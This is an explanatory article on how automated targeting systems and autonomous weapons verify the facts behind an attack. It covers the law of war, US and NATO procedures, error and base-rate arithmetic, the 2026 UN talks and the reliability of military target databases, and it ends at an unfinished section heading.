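# How Automated Targeting Systems Verify the Facts Behind an Attack

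## What does a targeting decision assume to be true?

Automated targeting is the use of software and sensors to find, identify or attack targets in war. Decision-support software goes back to the 1970s, and the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, entered service in 1980. The range of jobs has grown since then, and software now picks out vehicles in drone video, links telephone numbers to addresses and, in some weapons, chooses what the warhead hits.

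There are two kinds of automated targeting system. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves approval to a person. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The distinction matters because a criticism that is right about one military system may not apply to another, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"*.

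The international lawyer Aurel Sari reports in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a draft definition of autonomous weapons, before a UN expert group in June 2026, excludes any system if the people behind the attack determine the specific target. Some delegations objected to wording of this kind because a system could then be excluded even if a person only rubber-stamps its proposals. The text is not final. In November 2026, states gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In any case, the label does not show whether anyone checked the facts behind an attack, only who approves it.

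Both kinds of system depend on factual premises, which are claims about the world that must be true for an attack to be justified. Verification means checking those claims against evidence before and during an attack. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to check them.

### The premises of one attack

Take a strike on a two-storey building at the edge of a town, which an army believes to be an enemy barracks. At least six things have to be true:

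1. The building exists.
2. It stands at the coordinates in the army's file.
3. It is the building that the intelligence reports were about, and not the clinic next door.
4. Soldiers use it as a barracks now, and not only when an analyst last looked.
5. The number of civilians in and around it is roughly what the planners think it is.
6. All of this stays true until the weapon arrives.

Some of these premises are harder to verify than others. A recent satellite image may confirm that a building exists, and its position can be measured. Its function is harder to verify because its use can change without the structure changing. The British military manual, which Sari cites, gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. The number of civilians can change within the hour. The last premise is a forecast, so evidence gathered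 beforehand can support it but cannot prove it. Outlook India (2026) notes that it can fail if civilians enter the area or a person's status changes before the weapon strikes.

### A planned strike from stored records

Suppose first that the army works from a file. NATO's procedure for planned strikes, the joint targeting cycle, begins with discovery. Analysts find something of interest and locate it to standards that commanders have already set, including the largest error in position they will accept. The assumptions that the target exists and is at a given location come from this stage. In the next stage, target development, analysts work out what the object is and what it does for the enemy, which adds assumptions about its identity and function. They put the result in a target folder, which is a form of target record, a stored entry that gives a target's location, function, sources and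 dates.

Decision-support systems already do a good deal in these early stages. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect and classify objects. According to the published reports that Sari draws on, Israel's Habsora cross-references telephone, imagery and location data, and can confirm that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Such a match would support the claim that the telephone is at that address, but not the separate claims about who carries it and whether the address serves any military purpose.

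NATO also has a quality control stage, in which staff assess whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. Sari considers this step hard to automate because a source's credibility depends on context that is difficult to reduce to a formula. Software can search for corroboration, but a second source adds little unless it is independent of the first. For example, two databases that copied the same old survey will agree about a building even if the building has changed since.

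Staff then validate the target by deciding, with legal advice, whether the object described in the folder is a lawful military objective. They place it on a list of permitted targets, a restricted list or a no-strike list, which protects places such as hospitals and schools from attack without special clearance. The no-strike list does not protect a hospital that is missing from the list or recorded at the wrong location. Planners next rely on the civilian premise when they estimate the expected harm and weigh it against the military gain. A commander approves the final list.

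Sari rightly stresses that headquarters validates the target as the target folder describes it, perhaps weeks before the strike, and that only the last step, positive identification, ties the folder to something on the ground. In that step, the operators about to attack look at the object, by eye or through sensors, and satisfy themselves that it is the validated target. This can catch a wrong building, but it is much less able to catch an error in the folder. If the file describes a two-storey building of a certain shape at certain coordinates, a former barracks may match it as easily as a working one. Sari also cites research noting that a single source can sometimes suffice for a formal positive identification, even when it carries no information about the object's military status.

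After release, a bomb that steers to fixed coordinates cannot check whether a barracks or something else is standing there.

NATO uses a compressed procedure called dynamic targeting for targets that turn up too late for the planned cycle. The same checks follow one another quickly, often within a single team. The information about the target is more recent, but there is less of it.

### An autonomous weapon sent into an area

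When there is no folder on the individual target, people describe a class of things in advance, and the weapon searches for a member of it. This description, called a target profile, is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. The sensors might measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radar signals, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. According to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a profile might be the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person, and whoever activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when.

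Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, its operators set the search area and load a library of signals from hostile air-defence radars. The weapon flies there, compares any radar emission it detects with the library, and dives at the source of any match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack.

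Existence, location, identity and present function therefore all rest on a sensor reading taken during the attack. This is an advantage over a folder, because the reading cannot be years out of date. But the library is a stored record too. A signal that resembles a hostile one, by accident or because the enemy has imitated it, could also match.

A radar signal carries no information about who is standing beside the antenna, so people have to make an assumption about civilians before launch. That assumption must hold across the whole search area for as long as the weapon is in the air. Armed forces have mostly managed this by choosing where to attack. The ICRC observes that they generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or behind barriers, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

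For weapons with a wider remit, Sari sees three ways to assess civilian harm after launch. The weapon could send its sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack. It could assess the harm on its own, which he thinks current AI is not good enough to do. Or programmers could make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its usefulness. Even this cautious option requires the weapon to recognize civilians, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

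The Harpy's task is also easier than most, because the emission it detects is what makes the object a target. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software recognises objects in camera images. In ordinary use the pilot allocates a target to each bomb, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns. It would identify them by learned features of appearance, which are only a proxy for military function. Rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but the weapon could still mistake a lorry for one.

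The following comparison shows where each premise enters the decision and the last point at which it is likely to be checked, for a strike planned on NATO's cycle with a coordinate-guided bomb and for a weapon like the Harpy.

| Premise | Planned strike: enters at | Planned strike: last check | Autonomous weapon: enters at | Autonomous weapon: last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Discovery | Operators' look before release | Sensor detection | Continued signal |
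| It is at this location | Discovery | Operators' look before release | Sensor detection | Continued signal |
| It has this identity | Target development | Positive identification | Match with the library | The match, or a supervisor if there is one |
| It has this function now | Target development | Commander's approval; operators only if the use is visible | Choice of profile, then the match | Continued signal |
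| These civilians are near | Harm estimate before approval | Operators' look before release | Assumption about the area | A supervisor, if there is one |
| Nothing changes before impact | Assumption at release | None, unless someone can divert the bomb | Assumption at launch | Abort if the signal stops |

### Wrong facts, stray weapons and bad judgement

Attacks can also go wrong for reasons other than a false premise. If the barracks had become a clinic and the bomb hit exactly where the crew aimed it, the premise was false, and a more accurate bomb would only have made the clinic's destruction more certain. If the building was a barracks and a faulty fin carried the bomb into the next street, the weapon missed. If the commander knew every relevant fact, including that forty civilians were inside, and accepted their deaths for a trivial gain, the value judgement was wrong.

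Errors of premise can look like other kinds of error. A bomb that flies accurately to mistyped coordinates looks like a miss to people on the street, but the error is in the premise. Likewise, a commander who accepted a risk to an estimated four people, when the true number was forty, may have judged soundly on a false figure.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine. Outlook India, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then appeared to select the precise target, which investigators believed to be propane tanks. The account comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic examiners, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If this account is right, the target recognition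 may have worked as its makers intended. The operators may have wrongly believed that the station was supplying an army, or they may not have cared, and the wreckage cannot show which.

### How small doubts add up

Take five of the six premises, leaving out the one about civilians. Suppose that each is 98% likely to be true, and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one carries no information about the truth of the others. The chance that all five are true is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.98⁵, which is about 90%. Roughly one such attack in ten would rest on at least one false claim, although no single claim looked doubtful. To bring the whole up to 98%, each premise would have to be about 99.6% likely. (The 98% is an illustration and not a measured rate.)

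Real premises are seldom independent. One old survey may be the source for a target's location, identity and function. However the five premises are connected, the chance that all are true is between 90%, if the errors never coincide, and 98%, if the premises all fail together or not at all. Shared sources tend to raise this chance, but they also make errors harder to notice, because a reviewer who compares the entries will find them consistent even when they are all wrong.

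When real targets are rare, most of the alerts from recognition software can be wrong even if it misclassifies few of the objects it examines. For example, a system might examine 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. The base rate, or share of real targets, is then 1%. If the system finds 95 of the launchers and mistakes 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles for launchers, it produces 198 false positives. Fewer than a third of its 293 alerts are correct.

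If half of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same software would produce 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so about 98% of its alerts would be right. A commander therefore cannot judge from a test's error rate how far to trust a particular alert without also having some idea of the base rate. A decision-support system would send the earlier 198 false alerts to a human reviewer, whereas an autonomous weapon could attack in response to any of them.

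This all assumes that error rates from testing still hold in the field. They may not, because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Software trained on clear pictures of clean vehicles may later have to identify the same vehicles under netting, in snow or half burnt out. War makes such differences likely, and some are deliberate. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict, because hacking, false signals, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons are more common than in peacetime. If the share of ordinary vehicles that the imaginary system mistakes for launchers rose from 2% to 10%, it would raise 990 false alerts alongside its 95 correct ones, and about one alert in eleven would be right.

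## What do law and policy require an attacker to verify?

If only one alert in eleven is right, a commander is not allowed to attack all eleven vehicles based on the alerts alone. The main written rules on this are in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I. The rules make no exception for software, so they apply equally to a target that an analyst found and to one that a decision-support system recommended, although the drafters were thinking of scouts, pilots and aerial photographs.

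### The duty to check

Article 57(2)(a)(i) obliges anyone who plans an attack, or takes the decision to launch one, to make every feasible effort to check that the target is a military objective, that it is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, and that it has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. They must also check that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature, so correctly identifying one is usually enough to establish that it is a military objective. For a house, which contributes only if, for example, soldiers are using it, the attacker also needs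 evidence of its present use.

The word "feasible" limits the duty. When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that the duty covers what is feasible given the circumstances and "the information and means available at the time", according to the text kept by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Britain's declaration adds that both humanitarian and military considerations count. Lawyers call the checks that pass this test feasible precautions. A platoon under fire may have to act on a glimpse, but a headquarters with three weeks to plan can't justify doing the same. An army with more sensors also has more means available. If planners could easily have sent a drone to look at the building that morning, it is hard to see how they did everything feasible by relying on the file.

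In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia and concluded that this duty was "high but not absolute". Commanders had to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and their forces had to use the available technical means to identify targets, but both had some discretion over which resources to use. If the committee was right, the duty begins before the aircrew's final look at the target and includes maintaining target records.

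Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule applies not only to planners but also to pilots and drone operators, who may be the only people who see children near the target. Its weakness is that "becomes apparent" does not expressly require anyone to keep looking. Article 57(1) partly makes up for this by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations.

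The Protocol also has two presumptions for doubtful cases. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), when in doubt, attackers must presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools, are not in military use.

These presumptions help only if someone has a doubt. Suppose the barracks in the earlier example became a clinic two years ago and nobody updated the file. The planners read "barracks" and feel no doubt, so the presumption doesn't apply. Only the duty to verify can guard against a confident mistake of this kind.

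### Which armies do these rules bind?

The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Some of the countries whose armies have invested most in automated targeting are therefore not parties. As a treaty, the protocol does not apply between Iran and the United States or Israel, so it does not apply as a treaty to the strike on the school in the Iranian town of Minab.

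States that have not joined the treaty must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that form when states follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Sari counts the duty to verify among these rules, following the ICRC's study of customary law.

The presumptions have been more controversial. The 2016 edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which guides its commanders and lawyers, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, was among its critics. The department reversed its position in July 2023, and the revised manual says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders acting in good faith need not be certain, but they may not attack on hypothetical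 or speculative grounds.

Much depends on how "indicates" is read. On a generous reading, any alert from recognition software is information that would be enough to rebut the presumption. That reading is hard to reconcile with good faith if the commander knows that ten out of eleven alerts are wrong. It is easier to defend if the commander hasn't been told the error rate, which is a good reason to make sure commanders are told.

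### How certain must an attacker be?

Neither the Protocol nor the Manual gives a percentage. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can supply one if somebody is willing to put values on the outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that the target is what the attacker believes it to be, *B* the benefit of a right attack and *C* the cost of a wrongful one. On average the attack gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

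*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If the harm of a wrongful attack (*C*) equals the benefit of a right one (*B*), the probability that the attack is right (*p*) must exceed 50%. If *C* is 20 times *B*, *p* must exceed 20/21, or just over 95%.

Another way to write the rule is *p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*B*. This means that the ratio of right alerts to wrong ones has to be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. The imaginary launcher-hunting software from the previous section shows how much this depends on where an army uses it:

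| Vehicles examined | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Chance that an alert is right | The rule allows an attack only if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% launchers, 2% of others mistaken | 95 | 198 | 32% | 0.48 × *B* |
| 1% launchers, 10% of others mistaken | 95 | 990 | 9% | 0.10 × *B* |
| 50% launchers, 2% of others mistaken | 4,750 | 100 | 98% | 47.5 × *B* |

In the first two rows, an attack based on the alert alone would be justified only if the attacker considered wrongly destroying a civilian vehicle, with whoever is inside, less than half as bad as destroying one launcher is good. Almost nobody would defend that, so the alert can only be a reason to look more closely.

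The probability in the formula is also the probability that all the factual premises are true. In the barracks example, five independent premises were each 98% likely to be true, but the chance that all five were true was only about 90%. The attack therefore fails a 95% test even though each premise passes it.

An attack that passes the threshold may still be unlawful, because Article 57 requires a further check whenever one is feasible. The formula leaves out that option and compares attacking only with doing nothing. Suppose that *p* is 96% and *C* is 20 times *B*. Attacking at once has an average value of 0.96*B* − 0.04 × 20*B* = 0.16*B*. If a further check could settle the question without letting the target escape, the attacker would strike only in the 96% of cases where the belief was true, and the average value would rise to 0.96*B*. Real checks are less reliable than this, and delay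 has its own disadvantages.

Michael Schmitt, one of the best-known American writers on the law of targeting, does not think the law contains a fixed threshold. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), he and Michael Schauss ask what a reasonable attacker would do in the same or similar circumstances. The certainty required then varies with the context, including the military value of the target and the harm a mistake would cause. As in the formula, a more valuable target justifies a greater risk of error, but Schmitt and Schauss assign no numbers.

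Haque takes a stricter view in *Law and Morality at War* (2017). He argues that attackers should not accept less certainty just because a target is valuable. Someone who deliberately kills a person in the mistaken belief that he is a fighter does him a grave wrong, and on Haque's account a military gain elsewhere does not simply offset that wrong. He concludes that attackers should presume a person is a civilian unless they have strong evidence otherwise, even if waiting for that evidence puts soldiers at some risk. The British government took nearly the opposite position when it ratified the Protocol, declaring that the presumptions apply only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that they do not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

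The difference would matter most for a target such as a suspected rocket launcher that may be about to fire on a town but has been identified with only 60% certainty. Under Schmitt's standard, a reasonable attacker might fire because the target is so valuable and there is so little time, but firing would be much harder to justify under Haque's approach.

Many lawyers reject any numerical threshold, for serious reasons. A destroyed launcher and a dead family can't be measured in a common unit. The attacker would choose the values, and could lower the threshold by claiming a larger benefit. A soldier at a checkpoint cannot calculate *p*. A published figure of 95% might come to look like permission to be wrong one time in twenty, and staff might stop checking once they reached it. Courts have preferred a test of reasonableness. When the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general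 Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, it asked whether an attacker with the available information could reasonably have believed that the target was military.

Automated systems, however, need a numerical threshold. Recognition software produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a decision-support system raises an alert or an autonomous weapon attacks. If lawyers and commanders decline to discuss the threshold, an engineer will choose it. It would be better to set it openly, taking the expected base rate into account, and to treat it as a minimum that never replaces a feasible check.

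### Who verifies when the weapon chooses the target?

With a decision-support system, the requirement is fairly simple on paper. Whoever approves the target must verify it first. With an autonomous weapon, it is harder to say what must be verified, because the law protects particular people and objects, while the commander approves only a class of them.

Sari separates the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether an object that fits the information is a lawful target, and individuating the target, which means choosing one particular object to attack. For the Harpy, people collect the radar signals for its library, judge from earlier tests how far to trust a match, and decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets as a class. The weapon adds its own sensor reading, and only the weapon chooses the particular radar to attack.

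He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual object attacked and is not met until something has identified that object. A commander therefore cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon. If he is right, the assessment of civilian harm is also incomplete at activation, because it depends on having a verified military target.

According to Sari, the ICRC disagrees and holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch, and that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. A commander cannot individually verify an object that nobody has found yet, but can sometimes verify a general statement that covers it, for instance that every radar of a certain type now transmitting in a small stretch of sea belongs to the enemy. No such statement is likely to hold for a weapon that searches a town for several hours, so on the ICRC's reading the commander could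 not lawfully launch it.

The US Manual takes a third approach, stating that the law of war places obligations on people and does not require weapons to make legal determinations. On this view, the weapon's sensors are another tool the commander uses, as an artillery officer uses a radar.

These positions are closer than they look. All of them hold a person responsible for the decision to rely on the weapon, and that decision is only as sound as the reasons for expecting the weapon's matches to be correct in that place and for that length of time. The most sensible answer combines them: the machine makes the last check of the facts, and the commander must have good reason to trust that check. Sari's interpretation has the further advantage that the duty to verify continues after launch, when a premise of the attack may stop being true. Its danger is that people may treat the machine's check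 as final and hold nobody responsible when it is wrong.

It remains an open question how far in advance of an attack a legal assessment may be made, how long it stays valid after activation and whether someone has to keep it up to date. Sari cites researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute who raised these points in 2021. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack raises a related problem when a loitering weapon has no radio link, because a supervisor who learns that a clinic has moved in beside the radar cannot call the weapon back. The weapon can abort by itself, but only in response to something its sensors can detect.

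### Human judgement in national policy

Policy debates have concentrated on the human role. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013, and many of the governments that want a treaty have adopted it. The US Defense Department prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it has used since 2012. "Control" suggests that a person can still influence what the weapon does, whereas "judgment" can be exercised earlier, when choosing the weapon, area and time. "Appropriate" allows the level of judgment to vary with the situation.

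Neither phrase refers to whether the person has the facts right. An officer can have complete control over a strike on a clinic that is wrongly listed in the target file as a barracks. More human control improves verification only if the human has information that the machine lacks and the time to use it.

The US formula comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, last rewritten in January 2023. The directive also requires thorough testing of hardware and software. It uses "verification" in the engineering sense of showing that a system meets its specification, not in the sense of checking that a building is a barracks. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures, a requirement that directly addresses distribution shift. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and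 area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or request further instructions. Significant software changes require new tests, and senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

Some systems are exempt from the senior review, notably supervised ones that defend ships and bases against fast incoming attacks. The review also does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive, as quoted by Sari, defines as weapons intended for use against individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Headquarters software such as Project Maven is not a weapon, so a policy written for weapons does little to ensure that the records behind the software's recommendations are current.

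The policy was under pressure in 2026. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described an American push for fully autonomous AI-guided weapons and a senior special operations officer's warning that violence must land "only where we intend it". Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. In August 2026, Sari still cited the January 2023 text as the department's policy.

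Britain is debating whether a person must always choose the target. The government's 2022 policy on military AI opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by June 2026 defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". That argument concerns speed and competition and has no bearing on whether the targets would be the right ones. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raised concerns about civilian casualties and criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether machine selection had made its attacks more or less accurate. Even if the policy changed, Article 57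 would still bind Britain as a party to the Protocol.

The ICRC's proposed limits relate more closely to verification. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting the rest to objects that are military objectives by nature.

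The last rule would remove one of the hardest premises to verify, the target's function, because correctly identifying a warship or an air-defence radar largely establishes what it is for. The ban on targeting people deals with a harder case, since a fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded gains protection but looks much the same. The drawback of the ICRC's approach is that an army could not send an autonomous weapon after an ordinary lorry full of ammunition, even though the lorry would be a lawful target. The army would have to find the lorry by other means and have a person select it.

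### What the UN talks have produced

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted non-binding "elements of an instrument" by consensus.

The GGE on LAWS first had to agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described one as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained that the final characterisation, in paragraph 25, also depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for.

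He also clarified the exclusion for attacks in which people determine the target. They may determine a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. Naming a class of targets is not enough, because the system would still decide which objects to attack. This distinction is sensible, but a weapon sent against one known formation may still have to distinguish its vehicles from civilian vehicles such as buses. Outsiders will also find it hard to check whether attackers respect the distinction. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

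The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarising the rest a few days later. The elements affirm that the law of war applies and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance. They call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. They also cover responsibility and accountability.

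This adds a condition to existing law that is useful for verification. A commander needs to understand a weapon's likely effects in a given place to have good grounds for relying on its matches there. But the chair's summary sets no standard of certainty and no rule about the age or quality of target information. The French delegate did list "verification measures" among the contents, but "verification" in the transcript may be a translation of the French *contrôle*, which can mean either checking or control. The remark is therefore weak evidence for a new duty to check targets.

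The loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability matters more. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped them after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. Reliability is how often the weapon's matches are right, and traceability lets an investigator trace an attack back to the signal or record that led to it. France said that the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations still needed work, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

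Before the text was adopted, Turkey put a narrow reading of it on record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that each state already has. It also said that its consent did not mean it accepted these formulations as customary law. Other states need not agree with this reading, but a consensus text that allows it will settle few arguments about what an attacker has to check.

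At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, but its delegate offered no figures. This is possible if the weapons identify targets better than people do. The United States praised the characterisation and the passages on human judgement. It asked for more expert work on how existing rules apply and for states to share their practice voluntarily.

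Austria replied, in effect, that more deliberation would not settle questions that were still open after ten years. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, partly to avoid differing national interpretations. South Africa also asked for a negotiating mandate, and Switzerland wanted a binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments. Austria's point about interpretations is a strong one for verification, because states already disagree about the presumptions and about how much doubt rules out an attack. A binding treaty that only repeated the September elements would not resolve those disagreements.

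Support for negotiations had grown by the November review conference. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September, and a Swissinfo report cited in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) put the number at nearly 100. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). But the conference works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Delegates replaced "negotiate" with "develop" after some delegations objected, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

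The resulting mandate gives the expert group until 2028 to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal status, including that of a binding protocol. The mandate does not change what attackers must verify in the meantime. Because it concerns autonomous weapons, the group's work may not address software that recommends targets to people, or the records that software relies on.

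## How reliable are the records of places and buildings?

American forces have drawn most of their records of places and buildings from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence on foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, manages the database. Errors in it carry over into decision-support software that uses its data. They can also affect an autonomous weapon if the people who set its search area use the database to find the hospitals and schools they must avoid.

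The rules for making an entry are unusually public. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a newly disclosed 230-page manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) later revised the discussion of target development in their main targeting doctrine to match the manual. The Pentagon may have changed some details since.

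### Making a target record

Suppose analysts are writing the entry for the barracks at the edge of town. They first give it an identifier, made up of a number for the whole installation and a suffix for the particular facility, so that a barracks and a clinic on the same base have separate entries. They then add a code for its function, measure the coordinates of its centre on satellite or aerial images, and draw its outline.

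Most of the rest is free text. Analysts describe the facility's layout and function, why the enemy needs it and what would happen if it stopped working, and they list their sources. Each remark has a date and a confidence label, but both are less informative than they look.

The "date of last information" is the date someone created or revised the remark. If an analyst in 2026 rewords a paragraph based on a 2019 photograph, the seven-year-old evidence could therefore get a 2026 date. The manual's sample record, for an invented communications centre, has a similar gap. Nearly all its remarks date from April 2012, but one agency comments on a graphic from July 2008. The system also sets the confidence label to "Truth Cannot Be Judged" unless an analyst chooses a label by hand, so a later reader can't tell whether somebody weighed the evidence and found it weak or skipped the field.

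Next, intelligence agencies vet the target by reviewing its folder and voting on it. In the sample record, the CIA and DIA concur and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specialises in maps and images, also concurs but asks the targeting staff to relabel an "unidentified area" as a recreation area and to count it among the places where civilians might be at risk. Vetting is good for this kind of correction, where a reviewer with different expertise notices something the original team missed.

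Vetting is weaker when the agencies have nothing to add. If no agency raises a concern about civilians, staff enter a standard sentence recording that the agencies submitted no concerns. Readers can easily mistake this for a finding that there are no civilians nearby.

In the next step, validation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the target to serve the commander's objectives as well as pass the legal check. As in NATO's cycle, the decision is based on the information in the target's folder. In a crisis, forces may attack targets that have been neither fully developed nor vetted.

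### The no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how regional commands compile no-strike lists, which also cover mosques, embassies and dams. Staff can begin by searching MIDB for function codes such as 43410 for hospitals and 49610 for primary and secondary schools. They add places that other agencies, allies and aid organisations report, and the regional commander or a delegate approves the list. Staff must compare the no-strike list with a target list whenever either changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

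The comparison is not fully independent, because both lists draw on the same database. Suppose the barracks has become a clinic but MIDB still has the old code. That code puts the clinic on the target list, and a search for medical codes will not find it, so it will be missing from the no-strike list and staff who compare the two will find no conflict. The comparison can still catch other errors, such as a building with two records or a target next to a known hospital.

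Reports from outside the database are therefore especially valuable, since a source such as a medical charity sends in its own coordinates rather than copying them from an old military file. The instruction also lets commands list a place before they have verified it. This is sensible because wrongly protecting a warehouse for a week usually does much less harm than bombing a clinic.

Coverage is likely to be uneven. Where a command has no target list or search area, analysts start with the national capital, then cover regional capitals, then other cities from largest to smallest. Places with fewer than 20,000 people come last, so a clinic in a small town may be missing from the records only because analysts have not reached that town yet.

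### How records go wrong

The most obvious problem is that sites change use, which is also a central question about the strike on the school in Minab. Under the no-strike instruction, commands are to estimate civilian harm from images no more than 90 days old. A commander can extend this to 180 days if there is no sign of change nearby. But according to a footnote, the limit does not set a standard for updating databases. Staff can therefore use a recent photograph alongside an old code for the site's function, and the photograph may not show that the code is wrong.

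The rules are more definite about removing protection than restoring it. If enemy troops take over a school, staff add a military record alongside the school's record. If the building shows no sign of reverting to use as a school after 12 months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commands to work with the responsible analysts to remove the school's record and leave only the military one. They recommend periodic reviews of such sites but set no deadline for checking whether the pupils have returned.

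Sometimes the correct information exists but is in another system. Only the organisation responsible for a facility's record, or someone it has given access, can change the main entry. Anyone else who spots an error must submit a change request and wait. Even after the main entry is corrected, the old version may survive elsewhere. According to OODA Loop, hundreds of other applications, some of them old, depend on the data.

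Coordinates can also be wrong. The no-strike instruction warns that some coarser images do not give positions accurate enough for the software that estimates civilian harm. It also tells DIA to look for inaccurate city-centre coordinates and for identifiers that do not match the names beside them. Free-text remarks can contradict each other, as they do in the sample record for the invented communications centre, which appears in an official manual on accuracy. One remark puts the site 37 kilometres west-northwest of "Main City" and another puts it 32.7 kilometres north-northeast, so the two positions are nearly 50 kilometres apart.

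Copying makes all of these errors harder to find, because entries taken from the same old survey will match.

### Belgrade, 1999

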